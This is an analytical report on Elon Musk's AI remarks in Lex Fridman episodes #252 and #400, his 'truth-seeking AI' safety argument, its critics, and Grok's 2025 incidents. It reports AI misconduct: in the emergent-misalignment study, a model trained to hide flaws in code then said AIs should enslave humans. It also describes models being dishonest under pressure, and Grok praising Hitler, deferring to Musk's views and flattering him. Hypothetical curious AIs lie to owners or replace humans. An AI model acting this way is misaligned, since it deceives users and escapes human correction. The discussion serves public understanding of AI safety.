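# Elon Musk on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2021 and 2023): xAI, truth-seeking AI and AI risk

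## What Musk said about AI in the two interviews

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded an artificial intelligence (AI) company, xAI. He discussed AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, in episode #252 (28 December 2021) and episode #400 (9 November 2023). ChatGPT came out between the two interviews, and xAI released its own chatbot, Grok, days before the second.

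Musk is known for saying that a "maximally truth-seeking" AI would be safe for humanity. He made that argument on other occasions, most fully in July 2023, but not in either episode, and the phrase does not occur in #400. In #400, he asked only that a truthful AI give answers an engineer could rely on. Episode #252 has almost nothing on the dangers of AI.

### Musk, Fridman and the terms they use

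Musk's worry about AI goes back to about 2012. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a lunch at SpaceX with Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. When Google tried to buy the company, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, referring to Larry Page, Google's co-founder (Fortune, 2023, citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk). Google still bought DeepMind in 2014.

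In late 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit. Musk left in 2018 after a struggle over who would run it. He kept working on AI at Tesla, mainly on self-driving software and later on a humanoid robot. He set up xAI as a for-profit company five years after leaving OpenAI's board, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

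Fridman came to Musk's attention through his research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His group had published a paper on how alert drivers stay while using Tesla's Autopilot, and Tesla then offered him an interview. Fridman said in his introduction to that first conversation, *Elon Musk* (episode #18 of the Lex Fridman Podcast), that he had accepted with full control over the questions and what he released. Episode #400 was Musk's fourth visit. The two talk for more than two hours at a time, about war, video games and God as well as technology, and Fridman rarely presses a point. He closed #400 by thanking Musk for his kindness and friendship. The episodes are therefore a good record of what Musk volunteers, but they don't show well how he would answer a hostile question.

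A chatbot such as Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks, and superintelligence means one far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. Many people who warn about AI, including Musk, mainly fear that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it.

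### Curiosity, physics and drift in #400

The discussion of Grok begins at 33:57 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, the source of the bracketed times below. (The times in the chapter list on the episode's page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *#400*, are all about ten minutes later.) Grok had a regular mode and a "fun mode", and Musk took the blame for the fun mode. He said xAI had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science-fiction novel, which he called a book of philosophy disguised as humor.

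In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer works out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Musk drew a lesson from this (35:00). He said people don't know the meaning of life, but the more they expand "the scope and scale of consciousness, digital and biological", the better they will know what to ask about the universe. He called this "a philosophy of curiosity". He was describing what he thinks is worth doing, and did not say that a curious AI would behave well.

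After Fridman remarked on the "cosmic grandeur" of Grok's answers, Musk turned to engineering (35:59), where he had not found other large language models reliable. They hallucinate, or confidently produce false statements, and by his account they do it most on important and difficult questions. He said Grok had "an aspiration to adhere to the truth of the universe as closely as possible" beneath its humor. He expected some error to remain whatever xAI did, but wanted to minimize how often the system is confidently wrong.

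That is a narrower target than truth in general. By this standard, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer but flags its doubt does less harm than one that gives the same answer confidently, so the standard concerns calibration (whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy) as much as knowledge. Musk also had a practical reason for caring, which was that people can use a model to invent things once they can count on it not to violate physics, but without that reliability the inventions are "wishful thinking".

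Musk also treated physics as a test for AI. Fridman asked whether Grok's successors might find a theory of everything that unifies general relativity with quantum mechanics. Musk answered that an AI that cannot figure out new physics is clearly not equal to humans, because humans have figured out new physics (38:38). This is a demanding test of AGI. Hardly any individual human could pass it, so the comparison has to be with humanity's best. Musk didn't claim that an AI that passed would match people at everything else.

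Musk said that "reality is the ultimate judge" of whether an answer is right (40:01), and that physics is the law while everything else is a recommendation. He had said nearly the same thing about rockets two years earlier, in #252. The claim is hard to dispute for rockets, because an engine either holds together or fails. Fridman went further and suggested that if a model understands physics, one can more reliably trust it on "the current state of politics in some sense". Musk neither endorsed nor disputed this. Fridman's suggestion doesn't follow from what Musk had said, because political questions seldom come with an experiment that settles them, and many depend on what people value. A perfect score in physics also wouldn't reveal what an AI was trying to achieve, which is the concern of alignment.

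Musk discussed a technical weakness of language models instead of taking up politics (40:28). A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Musk compared this to adding up a long series of vectors. If every vector points slightly the wrong way, the sum ends up far from where it should be. "A little bit of error adds up", he said, and many tokens later the text makes no sense.

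A toy calculation shows why length matters. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of sending the argument off course, and nothing later corrects it. The chance that a text of *n* tokens stays on course is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are never corrected.

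Musk's solution targets that assumption. The model should detect the drift, review its text as a whole and revise it, as an author rewrites the beginning of a book once the end exists. Fridman wondered whether revising might be what reasoning is, and whether it brings one closer to the truth. Musk described it as iterating on the draft "until it all adds up basically" (41:51). This seems partly right. Revision removes contradictions within the text, but a coherent story can still be false. To catch an error that is consistent with the rest of the text, the model still needs the check against reality that Musk had asked for a minute earlier.

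### The question about dystopia

At 1:04:22, Fridman asked whether Musk worried about AI or AGI enabling a dystopia, either the surveillance and fear of *1984* or the empty pleasure of *Brave New World*. In the latter novel, by Aldous Huxley, the state keeps people content with a drug called soma. Musk replied, "There's actually a real drug called Soma."

They asked Grok about this. It first described a muscle relaxant, then on a second try described the drug in the novel. Musk read that answer aloud and admired it. He said he had taken the muscle relaxant for a damaged disc in his neck. More seriously, he doubted that anyone should want a world of permanent happiness or enforced peace, since such a society might never change and might be "ultimately doomed". He never said whether AI could bring about that society or a worse one. By 1:10:38 they were discussing computer chips and electricity.

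Fridman returned to the subject at 1:16:22, asking how to keep AGI development from becoming a race. Musk called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra" who had pushed for oversight for over a decade, and he proposed an independent referee for AI companies. He then told several funny stories about regulators, including one involving a seal in headphones. He used the phrase "civilizational threat" for nuclear war (13:25) and for what he calls the "woke mind virus" (1:55:14), but never for AI. He had often said elsewhere that he still worried about AI, but he did not explain in this episode why he thought it dangerous.

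### The quarrel with Larry Page

He came closest to an explanation in a story about how OpenAI began (1:24:53). He said he and Page were friends, and that he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety, which Page "did not care about". Page called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human. Musk asked what team Page was on, and told Fridman that Page was "still on Team Robot". By then Google owned DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, employed two thirds of the world's AI researchers. OpenAI was founded in response. Musk said the friendship ended when he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

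Other people heard at least one such argument. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, report that it took place beside a fire pit at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, and that some of the thirty or more people there moved closer to listen. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist".

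The insult has support beyond Musk's word. The claim that Page didn't care about safety is more Musk's interpretation. In the account from the party, Page had a definite picture of a good future, one that did not require humans to stay in charge or even to stay separate from machines. Someone with that view will find much of what Musk means by safety irrelevant. That disagreement is about what is worth protecting, so better engineering would not have settled it.

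The date of the argument is less certain. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and says Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. Musk's remark that Google had already bought DeepMind fits 2015 better. Both dates could be right, since Musk has testified that he and Page "would talk for many hours about AI safety", according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*.

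Musk gave that testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, and his account was harsher than the one he gave Fridman. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Metz and colleagues report nothing so blunt from the party. By the time he testified, Musk had an interest in telling this story, because his case rested on having founded OpenAI for the sake of safety. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #73* explains that the jury ruled against him on 18 May because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the matter.

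Musk also complained to Fridman that OpenAI had gone from an open-source nonprofit to "closed source for maximum profit" (1:26:48). He said he had supplied all of its early funding, "over $40 million". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, puts Musk's donations at $38 million or more. Musk did not mention his own part in the turn toward profit. Four people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that in late 2017 Musk planned to take control of the lab, make it commercial and join it to Tesla, and that he quit when Altman and others pushed back.

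### What #252 contains

The earlier episode is less well documented. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #252 (2021)*, a page on a site that catalogues his statements, found no official transcript. The machine-made captions in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* drop some lines and don't name the speakers, so readers must infer who is talking from the order of questions and answers.

A large part of the conversation is about AI, but nearly all of that is about engineering, such as how Tesla's cars turn camera images into a map of the road and what a humanoid robot might do in a factory. AI doesn't come up when they discuss the end of civilization. After another speaker, apparently Fridman, mentioned nuclear weapons and pandemics, Musk said that civilization could die "with a bang or a whimper", meaning a third world war or a collapse in population. He cited a 1% chance per century of a civilization-ending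 event, a figure he credited to the physicist Stephen Hawking, to argue for a city on Mars as "life insurance for life". He also allowed for a calamity "that humans do to themselves", which could include AI, but he didn't name it.

Near the end, Musk and Fridman discussed unhappy intelligent machines while talking about the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, which has a robot that exists to pass the butter. Musk said it is possible to put too much sentience in a device, and that a super-genius toaster would hate its life because all it could do is make toast. Fridman suggested that careless design might produce depressed robots by default. Musk, judging by the order of turns, answered that robots are easier to reprogram than humans. He said you can change the "optimization function", the measure of success that the robot's software tries to maximize, and get "a cheery robot".

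It was a joke, and the worry in it is about the robot's welfare, but it is also the closest that episode #252 gets to alignment. It assumes that humans will know which function to write and will still be able to change it once the machine is cleverer than they are. People who worry about superintelligence doubt this.

Fridman's last question was about the meaning of life, and Musk gave the *Hitchhiker's Guide* answer that he would repeat in #400. It seemed to him "a fundamentally good thing" to expand "the scope and scale of humanity, and consciousness in general" (Musk Wiki took this wording from a separate set of captions), and he said this included "silicon consciousness". He and Page were not far apart on that point. They differed over whether humans had to be part of the expansion, and Musk gave no reason in either episode to expect that a curious machine would agree with him.

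## Would an AI that seeks truth spare humanity?

Musk had given a reason seven months before #400, in an April 2023 interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson. He said he would start "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", and he thought this might be the best path to safety. Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI "is unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". TechCentral reported that he also accused OpenAI in the interview of "training the AI to lie". The name TruthGPT didn't last, but Musk kept the argument when he launched xAI that July.

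### Three meanings of "truth-seeking"

Musk and xAI's founding team presented the company in a live audio talk on Twitter Spaces on 14 July 2023. In the machine-generated transcript on Readwise, he uses "truth-seeking" to mean three different things.

Truth-seeking can mean accuracy. Musk wanted the gap between what the system believes and what is true to be as small as possible. He said a model that predicts the most likely next word will give popular answers, so when nearly everyone thought the sun went around the Earth, such a model would have repeated that. This is close to the reliability he asked for in episode #400.

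Another is honesty, which means that a system says what it believes. Musk said xAI had to let its AI "say what it really believes is true". A model trained only on medieval astronomy could honestly say that the sun orbits the Earth and still be wrong.

He also meant a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. He said xAI's purpose was to build a good AGI that tries to understand the universe.

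A system can be accurate, be honest, or have the final goal of understanding the universe without the other two being true of it. An encyclopedia is accurate but has no goals. An AI whose main goal was to understand the universe might lie to its owners to get a larger telescope. Musk's safety claim depends on the final goal, because accuracy and honesty don't give an AI any reason to keep people alive.

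### The argument of July 2023

In its strongest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can give an AI the final goal of understanding the universe, and the AI will keep that goal when it becomes a superintelligence.
2. An AI with this goal will want interesting things to exist, because they give it more to understand.
3. Humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth with people on it is more interesting than Mars.
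4. The AI will therefore keep humanity in existence, and leave it free enough to stay interesting.

Musk, a self-described "huge fan of Mars", spelled out only the comparison with Mars. The part about freedom is a charitable addition, since without it the argument implies only that humanity would survive. He was fairly modest about the idea, calling it "my sort of theory" and "probably the safest approach" (Fortune, 2023). Two days earlier he had discussed it with two members of Congress. He told them that a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but that the chance of a bad one was not zero, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

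Musk defended truth-seeking partly by criticizing the obvious alternative, which is to program an AI with morality. He objected that somebody would have to decide whose morality. He also feared what he called the inverse morality problem, or the Waluigi problem. Luigi is a hero of Nintendo's Mario games, and Waluigi is his villainous opposite. To make a model behave like Luigi, a developer has to teach it what Luigi is like, which gives it nearly everything it needs to play Waluigi. A small push might then flip it to Waluigi. Musk thought facts were immune to this because "physics is true" and there is no "not physics" to flip to.

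Musk also drew the lesson "don't force the AI to lie" from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the story, the ship's computer HAL 9000 has orders to take the crew to a mysterious monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies. Musk considered training an AI to be politically correct a way of forcing it to lie.

### What Musk has added since

By December 2025, Musk had added beauty to truth and curiosity. He told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath on a podcast that "truth and beauty and curiosity" matter most for AI, according to Newsio (2025). In an undated quotation on Quotewise, he said that truth keeps the AI from going insane, curiosity will "foster humanity", and a sense of beauty makes the future great, though he did not say whose sense of beauty the AI should have.

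A larger change came in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk said it would be foolish to assume that humans could keep control of AI once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, but people could try to give it the right values. He still thought a curious AI would want to find out "where will humanity go", but he also planned to remind it: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness."

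Musk was half joking, but he conceded a lot, because the AI wouldn't need the reminder if curiosity were enough to protect people. The reminder is also a moral instruction based on Musk's own morality.

Musk's latest long statement is an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026 and broadcast on 20 October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He again asked for truth and curiosity in AI. In a Chinese translation, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he says a superintelligence would probably not care about us, much as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle. He added that emotionally he would like humans to stay in control.

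The chimpanzee comparison fits badly with the 2023 argument that people are safe because the AI finds them fascinating. In the comparison, they are safe because the AI mostly ignores them, but scientists who are fascinated by an animal tend not to leave it alone.

### What would a curious AI do with people?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, made that objection within days of the xAI talk. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, "but this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations that take fewer resources. Even an AI that found happy humans interesting would eventually learn most of what it could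 from them and study something else.

Musk's comparison doesn't rule out any of this because it has only two options, humanity and no humanity. An AI seeking to understand as much as possible would compare keeping humanity with every other use it could make of the same matter and energy.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources, and each unit spent on telescopes and particle accelerators earns one point for interest. It can also leave humanity free, keep a small population under observation, or simulate human-like minds, but it picks only one because all three would teach it much the same things.

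| Future | Units used | Interest from people or simulations | Interest from the remaining units | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity left free | 40 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Small observed population | 5 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Simulated minds | 10 | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Musk's premise is true in this example, since a world with free humans scores 140 and a world without people or simulations scores 100. Free humanity is even the most interesting single item in the table, at 80 points. The AI still chooses the simulations, because they are nearly as interesting and leave more resources for other research.

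So Musk has to assume that free humans are the best use of the resources they take up, and that this will stay true as the AI learns. With these numbers, humanity would have to score more than 100 points or use fewer than 20 units.

A simulation contains only what the AI already knows or guesses about people, so real people can surprise it in ways that a simulation can't. Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI that was unsure what it might still learn from people would have a reason to wait. And the universe is large enough that a humanity that stayed on Earth would use almost none of its resources. (Musk wants humanity to spread to other planets, which would use more, though he would say it also makes us more interesting.) These arguments have some force, but they support keeping some humans alive much better than they support leaving them free, because people kept under observation could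 still surprise the AI.

The argument also depends on what "interesting" means. Most agents, most of the time, want knowledge as a means to something else. A company studies its customers to sell to them, and stops when further study no longer increases sales. An AI with only this kind of curiosity would lose interest in people once they stopped being useful to its other goals, so the safety argument requires an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. But nobody is curious about all truths equally. People will follow a stranger's divorce for weeks but have no wish to know how many grains of sand are on a beach. What humans find interesting depends heavily on what they care about, so a developer building a curious AI has to decide whose curiosity to give it, which is close to the question Musk hoped to avoid by leaving morality out.

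A defender could answer that a language model learns a human sense of what is interesting from human writing, and that may well be right. But the same writing is full of human morality, so it would also make morality easier to teach, and curiosity would lose its advantage.

### Can anyone build one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They reject the first premise of Musk's argument. "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI," they write in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They cite Grok's antisemitic outputs of July 2025 as a case where Musk's plan had already gone wrong. They think training an early AI to speak bluntly has little bearing on what it will pursue once it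 is far more capable.

Alexander describes how this could go wrong in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines developers rewarding an AI for acts that look curious and penalizing acts that don't. The AI explores jungles in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But many different goals would produce the same behavior. Its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be simplest if the solar system were empty. Or it might measure interest by complexity. Random noise is more complex than people by some mathematical definitions, so such an AI might replace people with noise.

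Alexander concedes that every developer has this problem, whatever goal they choose, but he thinks curiosity makes it worse. Developers can test today whether an AI follows orders, because customers use AI for office work, but they can't easily test what it would do with unlimited curiosity. An AI that follows orders would also stop when told to, while one whose final goal is curiosity might not. Musk evidently saw the value of a stop button, because in the July 2023 talk he wanted Tesla's humanoid robot to have a hard-coded shutoff that no update from the internet could change.

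The most promising reply on Musk's side came from a colleague in that talk, who said that engineers probably can't build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, so a company that wants to understand the universe should start by understanding how its own AI works. By 2026 Musk was also calling for tools that trace a model's errors to their causes, and praising Anthropic's work on them. If such tools could show what goals an AI actually has, that would answer much of the objection. But they would be just as useful for an AI with any other goal, so they don't give a reason to choose curiosity.

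Yudkowsky and Soares add that succeeding in building a truth-seeking AI would be no better. They say a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, since happy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Their argument leads to the same result as the table, ending in human extinction.

The step to extinction can be disputed. Transformer's *Book Review* complains that the two authors never explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. A reader answered below the review that human activity endangers more than half of primate species. Hardly anyone set out to harm them, but people wanted the timber and the farmland. The same answer applies to Musk's chimpanzees, because being ignored by a more capable species is safe only if that species has no use for your habitat.

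### Would knowledge bring good values?

Musk's conclusion could hold even if humans turned out to be dull. An AI that seeks truth might discover moral truths along with physical ones, and learn that killing people is wrong.

The standard objection is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Knowing more facts helps an agent pursue its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Two AIs could agree on every fact of human biology, and one might use them to cure people while the other used them to poison people. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so ordinary training might still tend to produce decent goals.

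Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can resist it. But to rely on a truth-seeking AI, they must also assume that it can find the moral truths and that those truths will move it to act. Philosophers have long disagreed about the second assumption, because it seems possible to know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway. An AI whose only final goal was understanding might learn that killing humans is wrong without changing what it does. The moral truths would also have to favor humanity, because a perfect truth-seeker would side with Larry Page if he was right that the best kind of intelligence should win.

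Musk told Patel that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany must have been very truth-seeking, or their work would have failed, and he named the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. This example supports Bostrom's view better than Musk's own, because von Braun was rigorous about rockets and still built them for Hitler.

Alexander has some hope for a related idea, an AI that reasons about morality better than we do. People who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery eventually noticed the contradiction. An AI might find contradictions we still miss, but it would need good principles to start from. Alexander would wait to try this until developers can reliably get AIs to follow orders.

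### Inversion, lying and honesty

There was little evidence for the Waluigi worry in 2023. Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and that he had never seen this make it flip and praise Hitler. He added that if inversion were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer boring moon rocks to people.

Later work makes Musk's worry about teaching an AI to lie look more reasonable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training data had users ask for insecure code for a security class. Training a model to deceive users in one narrow task can therefore make it behave badly elsewhere,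 which is roughly what Musk feared. But the experiment trained the model toward bad conduct, so it did not show that teaching good conduct makes a model behave well more broadly.

Sticking to physics doesn't prevent inversion either. Even if there is no "not physics", there are false statements about physics, and a system that knows the right answer can use that knowledge to avoid giving it. HAL is a doubtful example for a similar reason. As thezvi notes, the story is about a machine that did what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. An honest HAL with the same two orders could still have killed the crew.

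The weaker claim that honesty is one useful part of safety still holds. People can ask an honest AI what it plans to do, whether it took a shortcut, and where its own work might be wrong, even if it doesn't find humanity interesting.

But an AI that knows more isn't necessarily more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Training can help somewhat. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate report on its own answer, and rewarded the report only for honesty. The model often admitted to misconduct it had hidden in the answer, and training improved this modestly. But a model can only confess what it is able to tell about itself, and an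 AI with a subtly wrong idea of curiosity might sincerely describe itself as curious.

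## Has Grok been a truth-seeking AI?

Late in episode #400, Musk corrected Grok. Fridman had asked the chatbot what Musk had been wrong about and read its answer aloud (1:47:48 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's transcript). Grok began with Musk's 2018 "funding secured" tweet, in which he said he had the money to take Tesla off the stock market. Musk said he did have the money, and that a San Francisco jury had unanimously found him "not guilty".

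Grok also mentioned the rescue of boys from a flooded cave in Thailand that year. A British caver, Vernon Unsworth, had mocked the miniature submarine Musk sent, and Musk called him "pedo guy" on Twitter. According to Grok, Musk was sued over this and had to apologize and pay a settlement. Musk replied that there was no settlement and that he had won.

He blamed both errors on Grok "taking too much from the conventional media" (1:51:32). He wanted to add the court decisions to its training data because they were "completely the opposite of what the media wrote".

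### What the courts decided

Musk was right about the settlement. Unsworth sued him for defamation, and *Tesla boss Elon Musk wins defamation trial over his 'pedo guy' tweet* (Groom and Parsons, 2019) reported that a jury unanimously rejected the $190 million claim in December 2019 after about 45 minutes. Grok was right that Musk had apologized, but the apology came two months before Unsworth sued, after Tesla shareholders complained.

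Musk also told Fridman that Unsworth was not a cave diver and "was not part of the rescue team". He may have been right about the diving, since Groom and Parsons call Unsworth a cave explorer. But the judge's pre-trial order in *Vernon Unsworth v. Elon Musk* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2019) describes Unsworth as directing and assisting the Thai government in the rescue, and advising navy divers on where the children might be.

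The verdict also did not mean that the insult was true. According to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk Beats Back Defamation Lawsuit Over Insulting Tweet* (2019), a juror explained that it wasn't clear the tweet was about Unsworth, because Musk hadn't named him. Musk had also called Unsworth a child rapist in an email to a reporter and, according to the order, did not contest that this claim was false.

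The tweet about Tesla is a similar case. A jury cleared Musk of liability in February 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, according to Reuters' *Tesla investors lose bid for new US trial over Musk's 2018 tweets* (2024). But the jury did not find that the funding was secured. The trial judge had already found that Musk tweeted with at least reckless disregard for the truth, and told jurors to assume this, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Tesla, Inc., Securities Litigation* (2024). In another instruction, the judge asked them whether Musk "knew that the statements were untrue", which presupposes that they were.

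The investors also had to prove that the tweets were material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. The appeals judges thought the jury could reasonably have decided they weren't, partly because of testimony about a "handshake deal" to take Tesla private. Law360's *In re Tesla Inc. Securities Litigation* describes a similar later ruling by the trial judge, that the tweets were false but the jury had enough evidence to find them immaterial.

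Musk also confused two cases. He said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, had lost in San Francisco, but the plaintiff there was a shareholder. The SEC's case ended in a September 2018 settlement in which Musk admitted no wrongdoing, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Court upholds verdict clearing Elon Musk and Tesla*. Musk told Fridman he settled only because Tesla's banks would otherwise have cut off its credit and bankrupted it. The San Francisco jury didn't have to decide whether that was true.

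Training Grok on these documents would therefore have removed the false settlement, but it would also have given Grok better grounds for bringing up the tweet. Musk did accept some criticism, saying he had been "far too optimistic about autopilot" and was "pathologically optimistic on schedule". He probably believed that he was just correcting the facts, and on one point he was. But whoever builds a truth-seeking AI has to decide which of its answers are errors, and Musk, who owned the company that trained Grok, was proposing to change its training because of what it had written about him.

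### How Community Notes works

A few minutes earlier, Musk had praised Community Notes, a system that leaves such decisions to users instead of him. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a correction under a post only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful (1:45:02).

X publishes the code. Its core model tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum:

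rating ≈ *μ* + *b*(rater) + *b*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the average, and *b*(rater) is how generous that rater is in general. The product at the end represents shared viewpoint, and is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm estimates these leanings from the pattern of ratings, without anyone labelling users as left or right. *b*(note) is the approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. In the basic version, X shows a note when *b*(note) reaches about 0.4.

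Suppose 90 raters from one camp call a note helpful and 10 from the other camp call it unhelpful. A simple vote would pass the note with 90% support. If *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have leanings of +1 and −1, the model can fit every rating with *b*(note) = 0.2 and *f*(note) = 0.5. This gives ratings of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. With *b*(note) at 0.2, the note stays hidden, and it would stay hidden even if the first camp had 9,000 raters. A note that 80% of each camp liked would get *b*(note) = 0.5 and appear.

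Musk reasoned that if people who have disagreed in the past agree about something, "it's probably true". That is reasonable when the two camps tend to make different mistakes, but they can also make the same one, as in Musk's own example of the sun going around the Earth. The system also leaves many accurate notes hidden, because one camp will reject them on the most divisive subjects. Musk said he had yet to see an incorrect note survive for more than a few hours. Even if that is true of the notes X shows, it doesn't account for the false posts that never get one.

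Musk was most persuasive about who controls Community Notes. He said he couldn't change a note even with a gun to his head, and that because all the code and data are public, anyone can recompute the result and notice interference. Grok has no such check, and xAI can change its answers at any time.

### How xAI steers Grok

Some of Grok's failures have been unintended factual errors. In August 2024, five secretaries of state complained to Musk that Grok had given false information about ballot deadlines after Joe Biden left the presidential race. X then had the chatbot direct people to Vote.gov before answering election questions, according to Fortune (2024). Most of the more famous incidents of 2025 happened because somebody at xAI changed what Grok would say or because Grok followed Musk's views.

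xAI has three main ways to influence an answer: the model's training, the system prompt (instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message) and the sources the model finds when it searches the web and X.

Musk wanted to use the court decisions in training. He made the same complaint in June 2025 about Grok's reply to a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and said Grok was parroting legacy media. Days later he announced that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", removing errors and adding what was missing, and then retrain on the result. The model would be correcting the material it learned from, so unless something outside the model checked the corrections, its mistakes would go into the next version's training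 data.

Changing the system prompt is much faster, since it takes one edit. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without approval. The company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say who. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and a review before any employee could change the prompt, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

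The worst episode came on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the cause was xAI's own instructions. In its apology four days later, the company said that an update live for 16 hours had included instructions to tell it like it is, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremists. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

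Those instructions were presumably meant to make Grok more candid. But telling a model to give offensive answers provides no new evidence about which offensive claims are true, and telling it to match a user's tone pulls it toward what the user already believes.

xAI released Grok 4 a day after the MechaHitler posts, and users soon saw it search X for Musk's opinions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts before answering. Nobody seems to have told it to. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. This may be the most worrying of these cases for anyone who wants an independent AI, because the bias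 came from the model's idea of whose views it ought to have, and a reader of the published prompt would not have seen it coming.

In 2023, Grok began a list of Musk's mistakes by calling him more wrong than "a wrong-a-meter in a wrong factory". In November 2025, it told users that he was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James and ranked him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts, and many of the replies disappeared. Users were certainly competing to get the silliest answer, but that doesn't explain why it was so easy to get Grok to praise him.

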